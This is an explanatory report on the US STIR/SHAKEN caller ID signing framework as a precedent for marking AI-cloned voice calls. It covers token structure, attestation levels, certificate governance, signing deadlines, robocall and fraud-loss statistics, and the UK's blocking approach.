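# STIR/SHAKEN caller attestation as a precedent for marking AI-generated voice calls

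## Caller ID, cloned voices and the marks that could identify them

Caller ID shows the recipient of a call which number is calling. For decades nobody checked that number, and fraudsters learned to display false ones. Since 30 June 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has required large phone companies to sign calls cryptographically on the internet-based parts of their networks. The recipient's phone company can then check whether the caller may use the number displayed. The standards for signing and checking calls are called STIR/SHAKEN.

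Proposals to mark AI-generated speech rest on a similar idea. The party that knows where the audio came from marks it, and a phone company, an app or a listener later reads the mark and learns that the voice is synthetic. Phone companies have used their signatures for more than five years, often against the kinds of scam that a cloned voice could make more convincing.

### How a call travels, and who vouches for the number

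When someone dials a number, their phone company, called the originating provider, puts the call on the network. The recipient's phone company, called the terminating provider, makes the phone ring. Often the two have no direct connection, so the call crosses one or more intermediate providers on the way. In *Robocalls*, a study of scam and spam calls in 65 countries, Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) point out that these intermediaries may be in different countries and run different equipment. Older telephone networks set up calls with a protocol called SS7, internet-based ones use a protocol called SIP, and gateways translate between them.

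The calling number travels along this chain as one field in the messages that set up the call. On an ordinary home line the provider fills in the field, but with an office switchboard or an internet calling account the customer can often choose the number. Neither SS7 nor SIP has a built-in way to authenticate the number because, as Altwlkany and colleagues explain, the industry assumed that only trusted carriers would ever handle calls. Caller ID therefore began much like the return address on an envelope, which the sender writes and everyone else passes along. Each provider knows for certain only which neighbour handed it the call, so investigators looking for the source of a scam call have to work backwards from company to company, a procedure known as traceback.

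Caller ID spoofing means making a call display a number other than the caller's own, and many uses of it are lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the examples of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but shows the office number, and a business that shows its toll-free number so that customers call that number back. A domestic violence shelter may hide its number. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids sending misleading caller ID information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value".

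That legal test depends on intent, which no telephone switch can measure. A phone company can't block every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from, since that would also block the doctor's calls. Someone has to know who the customer is and which numbers that customer may use, and the originating provider is usually best placed to know both. Under STIR/SHAKEN, that provider records what it knows in a signature that travels with the call.

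Unlawful spoofers often display a familiar number, such as a local one or a government agency's, so that the recipient picks up. This is called "neighbour spoofing". Robocalls are calls that a machine dials, or that play a recorded or artificial voice. Many are legal, such as school closure announcements and appointment reminders for patients. Spoofing also makes it harder to tell where calls come from. About 90% of all robocalls appear to originate inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service cites a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that a significant proportion of the illegal ones, possibly most, start overseas.

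### How a cloned voice gets onto the line

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Cloning software learns from recordings of many speakers how text corresponds to sound and how voices differ. The user supplies a short sample of the target's voice, which can be a few seconds from a voicemail greeting or an online video. The software either extracts a compact numerical description of the voice from the sample or uses the sample itself as a pattern to continue, then generates speech in that voice from whatever text the user types. A related technique, voice conversion, converts the user's own speech into the target's voice with little delay.

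The clone can then be used on a phone call, either as a recording or live. A caller can prepare one message and have an autodialler play it to thousands of people. For a live call, the caller feeds the software's output into an internet calling program in place of a microphone. A language model can also write the replies, so nobody needs to be talking at the calling end. The phone network handles the cloned speech like any other audio. Altwlkany and colleagues note that text-to-speech and translation tools also let fraudsters produce audio in languages they do not understand.

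### Is the number genuine, is the voice synthetic, is the caller honest?

Almost any combination of answers to these three questions is possible, though discussions of "fake calls" tend to treat them as one question. Here a genuine number means one that the caller has a right to display, so the doctor's office number counts.

When a pharmacy calls from its own number and uses a computer voice to say that a prescription is ready, the voice is synthetic, but the number is genuine and the caller is honest. A scammer can speak live in his own voice while falsely displaying a tax office's number.

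Dishonest callers often have genuine numbers. Many robocalls ask the recipient to ring a second number, the callback number. The robocall may display a spoofed number, but the callback number has to be real, because the scammers want to receive the victim's call. Altwlkany and colleagues set up more than 100,000 phone numbers as bait, transcribed the calls that came in, and found a callback number in 33.6% of the US calls. RoboKiller, a call-blocking company, confirmed that four of the five most frequent US callback numbers belonged to scam robocallers. Checking whether those scammers have a right to their callback numbers would not expose them.

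An impersonation can also be convincing without a cloned voice. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults with funding from banks, phone companies and technology firms, includes interviews with victims. One woman had posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller posing as the sheriff's department then transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who wanted about $780 for surgery. She didn't know what the real vet sounded like, so the scammers didn't need to clone a voice. Most of the impersonation in the survey was similar. The most common false roles were tech support worker (19% of scams), bank employee (15%) and government, political or law enforcement figure (14%), and in most such calls the victim has presumably never heard the real person speak. A clone matters most when the victim knows the voice, as with a grandchild, a boss or a politician.

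Three tools can help determine whether a voice is synthetic. A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound that a matching detector can find. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to an audio file, of where the file came from. Both are provenance marks, which the maker of the audio or of the voice software has to add. The third tool, a general detector, is software that looks for traces of synthesis in the audio without needing the maker's cooperation. It estimates the probability that the voice is synthetic, and the estimate can be wrong.

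Neither these tools nor a signature on the number can show whether a caller is honest. STIR/SHAKEN uses only a call's routing data, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it cannot reveal the call's purpose, whether it is a scam, or whether the voice will be AI-generated. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a voice was AI-generated. It would flag the pharmacy's reminder, but it would not have flagged the call about the cats if a person was speaking.

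### What phone fraud costs, and how little anyone knows about the AI part

Americans reported losing $1.1 billion in 2025 to scams that reached them by phone call, according to FTC figures in Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). They reported losing $2.1 billion to scams that came through social media, about $1.1 billion through websites and apps, $639 million through text messages and $569 million through email.

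Phone fraud has the highest median loss per victim of any contact method, at $1,835, compared with $1,000 for texts, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. They cite an FTC dashboard consulted in December 2025, so the full-year median may differ somewhat. Phone calls made up only 11% of the reports in which people lost money, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), but they were the costliest contact method for people aged 80 and over.

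Altwlkany and colleagues attribute the $1.1 billion to robocalls in their abstract, but the FTC category covers all phone calls, including those dialed and spoken by a person. The FTC also sorts scams by how they began. In the Gallup survey, 15% of scams started with a phone call but 45% involved one at some stage, so the FTC counts a good deal of the fraud that passes over the phone network in other categories.

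Most victims never report the fraud. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and the agency collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown. Gallup found that 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. It estimated total losses to scams of every kind at $68 billion for the year, compared with about $16 billion in the FTC's reports. Gallup's estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on the 6% of respondents who said they had personally lost money, roughly 300 people. The average loss per scam in the survey ($5,578) was eleven times the median ($500), so a few very large losses could change the total substantially.

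The data on AI voices are much poorer. The FTC analysis has no count of them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, first put a figure on AI-related losses in its report on 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses.

That total covers much more than voice cloning. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. Investment fraud accounts for some $632 million, about 71%. The FBI says these schemes use AI to write conversations with thousands of targets at once and to fake videos and voices of celebrities. Another $30 million was lost to business email compromise, where fraudsters trick a company into making a payment, and that figure combines AI-written emails with cloned voices. Calls in the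 voice of a relative in distress, the scam most people picture, account for a little over $5 million, well under 1% of the total.

The count could be too low or too high, because victims who never suspected a clone don't mention one, and victims who blame AI may be mistaken. The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, citing the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraud didn't use AI. AARP's *New FBI Report* explains that the FBI collects reports of internet crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. Someone who took a call on a landline may not think of it as internet crime, and so may not report it to IC3. The FBI and FTC figures also overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

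Other estimates don't resolve the problem. In the Gallup survey, victims reported that 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, though victims may find AI hard to detect. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This figure appears to be the FBI's count of complaints scaled up for under-reporting, with the same loose definition of "AI-related". It is about 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about 7.1 times the FBI's total.

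Full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet, but the evidence for 2025 suggests that phone fraud costs Americans at least a billion dollars a year. The share that depends on a cloned voice is unknown, so the case for marking synthetic speech rests more on what the technology makes possible than on measured losses.

### Why the telephone rule is a precedent

STIR/SHAKEN is an unusually close precedent for predicting how marks on AI-generated voice calls would fare against phone scams. The FCC's mandate required the originating provider to attach a cryptographic statement about the call for the receiving provider to check. In a marking scheme, the firm that runs the voice software would take the originating provider's role, and would vouch for how the audio was produced instead of who may use the number. Much the same people would try to evade it, namely callers who lie about who they are for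 money and can switch suppliers when one becomes strict.

If fraudulent callers found phone companies willing to sign their calls, routes that dropped the signature, or ways to defraud people from numbers they properly held, they will probably look for equivalents in voice software. The parallel is not exact, because a phone company needs a credential to sign calls and anybody can download a voice model, which seems to make marking harder. But the United States' signing mandate still offers a basis for forecasting, since it applied to the same network and the same kind of offender.

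## How STIR/SHAKEN signs a call and who may sign

STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is the working group that designed the signature. It is part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is a specification for how phone companies should use that signature. Two industry groups, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, produced it.

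STIR/SHAKEN depends on public-key cryptography. A phone company keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a text, a string of characters that fits only that key and text. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

### One call from Washington to Denver

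Suppose a dentist's office in Washington calls a patient in Denver, and every company along the way uses internet-based equipment. The office's switchboard sends its provider an INVITE, the SIP message used to request a new call. The switchboard supplies the calling number in the INVITE's "From" field.

*Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) is the IETF standard for this step. It requires the provider to authenticate the customer, for instance by checking the switchboard's password, and to decide whether that customer may use the number. The provider also checks that the date in the INVITE is right to within about a minute. It then writes a PASSporT (a short token that describes the call), signs it with its private key and adds it to the INVITE in a field called the Identity header. The header also gives a web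 address for the provider's certificate, a file that identifies the provider and contains its public key.

The INVITE then travels through intermediate providers. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Caller ID authentication by intermediate providers*) require them to pass on the signed information unaltered, with a few exceptions such as technical necessity.

In Denver the terminating provider fetches the certificate and checks that an approved authority issued it. It then checks that the token is fresh, for which Peterson and colleagues recommend a limit of 60 seconds, and tests the signature against the numbers in the INVITE it received. The result goes to the provider's analytics software, which may combine it with other evidence about the call before letting the call ring, labeling it or blocking it. The IETF standard leaves that decision to the provider, which may block a call with a valid signature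 or let through one with an invalid signature.

### What the token contains

Wendt and Peterson (2018), in *PASSporT*, define the basic token. Wendt and Barnes (2019), in *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*, add the two fields that are specific to SHAKEN, "attest" and "origid". The Washington provider's token might look like this, with invented numbers and with spaces added for legibility:

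```
Header
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "ppt": "shaken",
  "typ": "passport",
  "x5u": "(web address of the provider's certificate)"
}
Payload
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest": {"tn": ["13035550178"]},
  "iat": 1791297000,
  "orig": {"tn": "12025550143"},
  "origid": "7c1e4b52-93af-4d08-b6e1-2f5a90c3d871"
}
```

The header gives the recipient's software the token's type, the signature method and the certificate's location. The payload holds the statement about the call.

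| Field | Meaning | Does the terminating provider compare it with the call? |
|---|---|---|
| orig | The calling number, here the dentist's office | Yes |
| dest | The number the caller dialled, here the patient's | Yes |
| iat | "Issued at": the time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:30 UTC on 6 October 2026 | Yes |
| attest | The attestation level: A, B or C | No |
| origid | A code for the point where the call entered the signer's network | No |

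The time and the destination are there to stop people from reusing tokens. Without "iat", a fraudster who obtained one valid token could attach it to calls for months. "Dest" prevents a quicker attack described by Peterson and colleagues, in which an attacker who receives a call from the victim copies the signed header and, within a minute, uses it to call the victim's voicemail as if from the victim's own number. The copied token doesn't match the new call because it lists the attacker's number as the destination. Call forwarding makes this check less reliable, since a legitimate forwarded call also arrives at a number other than the one the caller dialled.

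Nothing in the INVITE corresponds to "attest" or "origid", so the terminating provider has nothing to compare them with. Wendt and Barnes explain that these fields carry extra information from the signer. The signature proves which company wrote the "A" and that nobody changed it on the way, but it is equally valid if the "A" is false.

The "origid" code is meant for traceback. It means nothing to outsiders, but the signer can look up which gateway, customer or equipment it stands for. Wendt and Barnes recommend a fresh code for every call, because reused codes would let others work out which callers share a gateway.

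To sign, the provider's software rewrites the header and the payload in a plain alphabet called base64, joins them with a full stop and computes

signature = ECDSA(private key, SHA-256(base64(header) + "." + base64(payload))).

SHA-256 condenses the text into a 256-bit fingerprint, and ECDSA is a standard method of signing with elliptic curves. If someone changes one digit of the calling number, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

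The token covers only a small part of the INVITE, partly because of problems with an earlier IETF design. That design also signed parts of the message that intermediary equipment commonly altered, which would have invalidated signatures on legitimate calls. It also handled telephone numbers poorly. Peterson and colleagues believed nobody had deployed it.

### The token is signed, not encrypted

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May, describes providers as "encrypting" call information into the PASSporT, and says that the terminating provider uses the public key to "decrypt" it. That is wrong, or at best loose. The IETF standards define a signature over readable text. Base64 is only a way of writing data, and anyone can reverse it without a key. (Wendt and Peterson are a little loose themselves, and once call the signature method an "encryption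 algorithm".)

Every company that handles the call can read who is calling whom, and the signature lets it prove this to others. In a 2024 talk, *STIR/SHAKEN*, Brown and Grubbs called the system a looming privacy disaster for this reason. The owner of a stolen call log could dispute it, but a stolen PASSporT, the call's signed token, is cryptographic proof that one number called another, perhaps a suicide hotline or an abortion clinic. Brown and Grubbs surveyed 29 providers and found that companies kept the tokens for weeks or months.

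### What A, B and C assert

The signer uses the attestation level to state what it knows about the caller and the number. ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* reproduces the criteria from the SHAKEN specification, ATIS-1000074. To give an A or a B, the signer must meet every condition in that level's column.

| Condition on the signing provider | A (full) | B (partial) |
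|---|---|---|
| Is responsible for the origination of the call onto the IP-based network | Yes | Yes |
| Has a direct authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify the customer | Yes | Yes |
| Has established a verified association with the telephone number used for the call | Yes | No |

A signer gives a C, or gateway attestation, when it has no relationship with whoever initiated the call. The usual example is a company that receives calls from abroad. According to the FCC, the specification also permits a C when a provider can't meet the criteria for A or B.

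If the dentist's provider assigned the office its number, the provider can sign the call with an A. If the office rents the number from one company and places its calls through another, the second company knows its customer but has no record of the number, so it would normally sign with a B. A B or a C means only that the signer can't rule out spoofing, so an honest caller can receive either.

ATIS defines a provider's "customer" as whoever holds the account, which may be a reseller with thousands of clients. A provider can therefore truthfully say it has identified its customer without knowing who is calling. When the FCC wrote its rules on third-party signing, some companies and trade groups asked it to define the customer as the person or organisation that started the call. The FCC declined, partly because the change could disrupt arrangements that the standards clearly allow.

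"Verified association" is even looser. ATIS-1000074 lets "service provider policy" determine what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. Its only warning is that a provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous the provider is. Possible grounds include a business agreement or evidence that the customer has access to the number. Wendt and Barnes use the same phrase for the link between a customer and the device that places the call, such as a subscriber's account and SIM card. A company that wants to apply a loose standard when signing calls can find some support in these texts.

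The certificate doesn't prove the dentist's right to the number either. In Peterson and colleagues' example, the signer's certificate covers a block of a thousand numbers, and the verifier checks that the calling number is in that block. A SHAKEN certificate instead contains a code that identifies the phone company. The Denver provider can therefore be sure which company signed the call, but it has to trust that company about whether the dentist may use the number.

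In its May 2026 notice, the FCC proposed to write the three levels into its rules and to narrow what counts as verification. A provider could sign with an A if it had assigned the number itself or if it relied on a "delegate certificate", with which the company that assigned the number confirms cryptographically who may use it. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough.

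### Who may hold a signing certificate

Anyone can generate a key pair, so a signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Web browsers solve this problem by trusting certificates from a list of approved issuers. STIR/SHAKEN does the same, with three layers of organisation.

The industry set up the Governance Authority (STI-GA), the top body in the system, in 2018 under the auspices of ATIS. Its board represents the phone companies, and it decides who may obtain signing credentials and when to revoke them. It also selects the Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, which applies those policies day to day and approves the certification authorities, the firms that issue the certificates. In its report on 2025, the STI-GA wrote that one of its 15 certification authorities had closed that year and that several applicants had failed its review. The FCC counted 11 certification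 authorities in April 2026. FCC staff believe the changes in number were voluntary.

A provider first obtains a Service Provider Code token from the Policy Administrator. This token is separate from the PASSporT that travels with each call. The provider presents the token to a certification authority and receives a certificate. Certificates expire, so the provider has to present the token again from time to time.

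The FCC lists three conditions for the token. The provider must:

- have a current Form 499-A, which reports its revenue, on file with the FCC;
- have an Operating Company Number, an industry code for phone companies;
- appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, having certified there that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the rules on robocall mitigation.

Until May 2021, a provider also needed direct access to telephone numbers from the national administrators, which kept some companies out. The database listing replaced that condition. The 2026 fees range from $450 for the smallest providers to $97,500 for the largest.

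More than 1,900 providers were taking part by the end of 2025, including over 550 that joined that year. This is good for coverage, but the entry conditions are mostly paperwork, and the FCC complains that they include no assessment of whether an applicant is a legitimate company. The Governance Authority can revoke the token of a provider that misuses it, but has seldom done so over false attestations. The FCC at first stayed out of the scheme's governance because it did not know "the nature and scope of the problems that may arise". It now proposes to require stricter vetting.

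Brown and Grubbs point to weaknesses in the certificate system. It has no public log of certificates, so outsiders cannot easily spot one that a certification authority should never have issued. The whole system also depends on a single Policy Administrator.

### Signing through another company

Many small phone companies lack the equipment or expertise to sign calls, so they pay another company to do it. In "hosted" signing, a specialist firm runs the software in a data centre. In "carrier" signing, an intermediate provider adds the signature as the call passes through its network. Brown and Grubbs found that 45% of the providers they surveyed used a third party to sign or verify calls.

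For years the third party could sign with its own certificate. The signature then identified the third party instead of the provider that had let the caller onto the network, and a dishonest provider's robocalls could go unnoticed among the third party's other traffic. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), a rule in force since 18 September 2025, ended this practice. A provider may still hire a third party to operate the software, but the provider must choose the attestation level itself, and the third party must sign with the provider's certificate. Most of the 550 new participants signed up between June and September 2025, just before the rule took effect.

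Resellers without control over the necessary network equipment are exempt from signing. The wholesaler that puts their calls onto the network signs as the originating provider, and the reseller is its customer. The FCC encourages resellers to give wholesalers enough information to choose the right attestation level, but the 2025 rule doesn't require it. The May 2026 notice would require the company that deals with the caller to choose the level.

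### The deadlines, 2019 to 2023

Congress made the framework compulsory in the TRACED Act of 2019 (the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act). The Act set the June 2021 deadline and allowed delays where meeting it would cause undue hardship. The FCC then extended the requirement to the rest of the industry in stages.

| Deadline | Companies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
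| 30 June 2021 | Large originating and terminating providers | Sign outgoing calls, verify incoming ones |
| 30 June 2021 | Intermediate providers | Pass signatures on unaltered |
| 30 June 2022 | Small providers without their own network facilities | Sign and verify |
| 30 June 2023 | Small providers with their own facilities | Sign and verify |
| 30 June 2023 | Gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the country | Sign unsigned calls that display US numbers |
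| 31 December 2023 | The first intermediate provider after the originating one | Sign calls that arrive unsigned |

Small providers are those with 100,000 subscriber lines or fewer. All of them originally had until 2023 to start signing calls. The FCC set an earlier deadline for those without their own facilities because it found them likely to be a source of illegal robocalls, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). Callers could therefore still find small providers with no duty to sign for two years after the main deadline, and for the first year these included providers without their own facilities.

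Gateway and intermediate providers don't know the caller, so they should sign with a C. A C signature gives hardly any information about the number, but it records where the call entered the signed part of the network, so an investigator can start there.

The rules allow some gaps. Equipment that can't handle SIP is exempt, and calls that pass through it lose their signatures. Small providers that originate calls by satellite have an extension, as do companies that can't obtain a token. In late 2025 the FCC found 105 database filings that claimed the token extension, 1.13% of the total, and many did not fully explain why the company couldn't get a token.

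### What the designers claimed for it

ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* states the purpose as "end-to-end cryptographic authentication and verification of the telephone identity", which is the telephone number. ATIS's later framework document adds that the header conveys no identity for the customer or the caller apart from that number, which may not belong to one person alone. Brown and Grubbs write on one of their slides that STIR/SHAKEN is "NOT" an identity system for callers.

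Peterson and colleagues wanted to let honest callers prove their numbers, and they accepted that anyone in the path of a call could remove the header containing the proof. They also wrote that a signature's value depends on the security practices of the company that issues it, and that a verifier has "no magic way" to tell good signers from bad ones by looking at a message. They warned later designers against assuming that messages with valid signatures are always good.

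The designers expected reputation to provide the remaining protection against scams. Each signature identifies the company behind it and makes it hard for that company to deny having signed. Terminating providers could learn over time whose calls turned out to be scams and treat that company's traffic with suspicion. Fear of this might deter providers from serving scammers, and traceback would also be quicker. The theory is reasonable, but it works only if terminating providers act on what they learn and a provider with a bad reputation cannot return under a new name.

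A certificate shows only who signed and that the signer had permission to take part. Official descriptions sometimes overstate this, as when the FCC's May 2026 notice says that certificates are designed to affirm, among other things, that the caller ID information is trustworthy. The Governance Authority is more modest and says the framework was "never meant to be a silver bullet".

The designers also considered the call's audio. If a call uses a certain kind of encrypted audio, the PASSporT must include a fingerprint of the encryption key, so that an attacker who copies the token can't take over the conversation. Peterson and colleagues saw little point in proving who set up a call without similar assurance about what the parties then hear. However, the fingerprint only ties the audio to whoever set up the call, so the check still succeeds if that caller plays a cloned voice.

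## Robocalls, spoofing and fraud losses since the 2021 mandate

The signing mandate could have succeeded by reducing spoofing, illegal calls or fraud losses, but a drop in one doesn't guarantee a drop in the others. A scammer who switches from a spoofed number to a rented real one has stopped spoofing but still calls victims. A gang that makes half as many calls but chooses its victims better may take as much money as before.

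Most published figures count robocalls, which matches none of the three exactly, because many robocalls are legal.

### Five years of robocall counts

YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, publishes a monthly estimate of robocalls, both wanted and unwanted, that the FCC cites. By this measure, robocall volume has changed little. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives 52.8 billion robocalls for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025, and a range of roughly 50 to 55 billion a year over five years.

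Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) are more alarmed. Their report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, puts scam and telemarketing calls at 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the 2019 average. These figures are the unwanted part of YouMail's own count, not a separate measurement. YouMail's total barely changed between the two years, so the unwanted share must have grown, from about 49% to 57%.

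The nine-month average also doesn't show that volume had already begun to fall. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that volume peaked in April 2025 and fell every month until October, when it was 24% below the peak. It has since risen slowly. The January 2026 figures below come from Telecompetitor and the July figures from ConsumerAffairs (2026), both reporting YouMail's data. The monthly averages for all robocalls are YouMail's totals divided by the number of months.

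| Period | All robocalls per month | Telemarketing and suspected scams per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (average) | 4.4 billion | 2.14 billion |
| January to September 2025 (average) | 4.5 billion | 2.56 billion |
| January 2026 | 3.9 billion | nearly 2.2 billion |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion |

By July 2026, unwanted calls had returned to their 2024 level, but the apparent trend depends on the starting month. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) reports a fall of 2.1% from April's 4.2 billion and of 14.9% from a year earlier. In July, the total was about the same as a year earlier and 15% above the October low. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), a Detroit radio station's report from late October, opens by stating that unwanted calls are declining, and both the headline and this opening are defensible.

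### The university honeypot

YouMail's methods are proprietary, so an independent check is valuable. In *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) used a honeypot at North Carolina State University, which is a set of bait phone numbers. Software answers some of the calls with "Hello" and records what follows. The honeypot received just over 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. Prasad et al. infer that robocalls fell by 25% to 50% over the long run, and say they can't attribute the fall to any single factor.

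The range is wide, and the underlying numbers are even less certain. The paper's trend line shows 127 fewer calls each month, which would total only about 5% over the whole period. But its totals imply that daily calls fell by just over half, from about 7,200 before November 2021, when the honeypot began recording signatures, to about 3,450 afterwards. The drop came four months after the mandate and might be a result of it, but callers may also have learned to skip numbers that never produce a sale.

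The honeypot and YouMail results are closer than they appear. If unwanted calls in 2019 averaged slightly under 2.56 billion a month, the 2024 figure was about a sixth lower, so both sources show a decline up to 2024, though of different sizes. The honeypot study ended too early to record the rebound in 2025.

### Complaints and losses

Consumers sent the FTC 13.7 million complaints about unwanted calls between February 2020 and May 2024. Prasad and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of minus 1.5 complaints a day. If that means the daily count dropped by 1.5 each day, complaints fell by about a quarter over the period, but the line explains only 0.5% of the variation in the counts. Complaints are also a poor guide to whether calls are illegal. When people complained about numbers that had also called the honeypots, the categories they chose most often included "Other" and "Dropped Call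 or No Message".

Reported losses have gone up. Murray and colleagues cite FTC data in which the money lost to scams that began with a phone call rose 16% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The average loss among people who lost money was $3,690 in the first half of 2025, and WJR gives $3,973 for the first half of 2026. A few very large losses, or a change in who complained, could account for part of a rise of this size. Still, nothing in the loss data suggests that phone fraud has become less profitable. (Some totals in circulation are no help here. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, gives a figure that combines calls with text messages, which call signing doesn't cover.)

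### Nobody counts spoofed numbers

STIR/SHAKEN acts directly on spoofing, which none of these series measures. Apps, honeypots and consumers can identify the number a call displays, but not whether the caller had a right to use it.

The closest thing to evidence on spoofing is indirect. Prasad and colleagues report that robocallers increasingly use legitimate numbers in bulk, with valid signatures from the originating providers. This suggests that spoofing has become less attractive, which would be a narrow success, but it doesn't show how much spoofing remains. A second honeypot in their study, a commercial one that plays recorded replies to keep callers talking, received 948,775 calls from 544,129 different numbers in under five months, or fewer than two calls per number. Callers could produce that pattern by spoofing numbers or by renting thousands of them.

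Measuring the rate of spoofing properly would require tracing a random sample of calls and checking whether each caller had a right to use the number. Investigators instead trace calls they already suspect, which makes sense for enforcement but can't provide a reliable estimate of the rate.

### What the FCC credits to signing

In its May 2026 notice, the FCC says that STIR/SHAKEN deters spoofing, supports traceback, and supplies information to the software providers use to block and label calls. Another FCC document from 2026 calls the framework "effective when consistently and properly implemented" and adds that not all providers implement it that way. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) describes "uneven results" after roughly five years.

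Traceback has the best evidence. In Project Point of No Entry, the FTC took 31 enforcement actions against gateway providers, relying on 1,353 traced calls. Prasad and colleagues compared the recordings in the enforcement files with calls to their honeypots and found that about 99% of the targeted campaigns had stopped. The remaining campaigns spread their calls over several providers. One campaign, which threatened to disconnect the recipient's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten providers.

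The 99% figure needs careful interpretation. A "campaign" in the study is a set of calls that play the same message, so if a gang recorded a new script, its old campaign would count as stopped. Many robocall operations are also brief. Just over half of the callback numbers that the university honeypot collected were in use for less than a day. The study has no comparison group of similar campaigns that were not targeted. However, the honeypot first recorded the targeted campaigns, on average, 387 days before the earliest call in the enforcement files, so it seems unlikely that nearly all of them then ended by coincidence. The targeted campaigns made up 5.5% of the honeypot calls that the researchers could group into campaigns, so even stopping all of them would barely change a national total.

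The contribution of signatures is harder to determine, because the enforcement files contain no signature data. Traceback also improved because the industry now has a single clearing house for requests and the FCC requires providers to answer within 24 hours. Investigators can still complete only a few hundred tracebacks a month, and each can take days.

The main obstacle to blocking is that robocallers change numbers so quickly. Prasad and colleagues calculated that a blocklist built from FTC complaints could have blocked at most 21% of the calls to the university honeypot and 12% of those to the commercial one. Knowing that a number is genuine doesn't help much if nobody has seen it before. Knowing which provider signed the call could help more, because there are fewer providers than numbers and they are harder to replace. Labels such as "Scam Likely" appear while the phone is ringing,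 so recipients never saw them for the 362 campaigns that delivered their messages straight to voicemail.

The FCC has also removed providers from the network. Starting in December 2024, it warned 2,411 companies to correct deficient filings in its Robocall Mitigation Database. On 25 August 2025 it cut off 1,203 of them by forbidding other phone companies to carry their calls, and it had already cut off 185 others that month, according to Murray and colleagues. The removals were for deficient paperwork, so they may have included companies that carried no scam calls and missed companies that depend on scam calls but filed on time. Robocall volume fell in the two months after the August removals, but it had been falling since April.

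### Britain chose blocking instead

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, considered caller ID authentication in 2023 and decided against it "at this time" in February 2024, giving its reasons in *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024). Foreign operators don't have to follow UK rules, so calls from abroad showing foreign numbers would mostly arrive unverified, and a gateway's signature would show only where those calls entered the UK. Authentication alone wouldn't stop callers abroad from displaying UK mobile numbers, since genuine customers also call home while travelling. Introducing authentication would also be complex, costly and slow, and Ofcom thought other measures might reduce spoofing sooner.

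American results don't feature among these reasons, although researchers at Warwick University had told Ofcom that the effect on scams was unclear and asked for up-to-date metrics from the United States and Canada. (They were also proposing a rival method.)

The British alternative relies on whether a call comes from abroad. If a call enters the country from abroad but displays a UK landline number, the provider has good reason to suspect it without any signature. UK providers already had to block such calls when the number exchanged between networks was a false UK landline number. In July 2024 Ofcom extended this rule to the number the recipient sees, with effect from January 2025. *Ofcom updated CLI Guidance* (Comms Council UK, 2024) outlines the limited exceptions. Providers also block calls that display certain numbers that banks and public bodies use only for incoming calls.

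Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) reports that the major providers block about 1% of all calls entering their networks as suspected scam or nuisance calls. Ofcom says its measures have reduced opportunities to spoof landline numbers, which is plausible, but the 1% figure doesn't show how many scam calls still get through. In February 2026, 37% of phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months. In January 2024, 24% of mobile users and 27% of landline users had reported suspicious calls at least weekly. The questions differ, so the two surveys don't show a trend.

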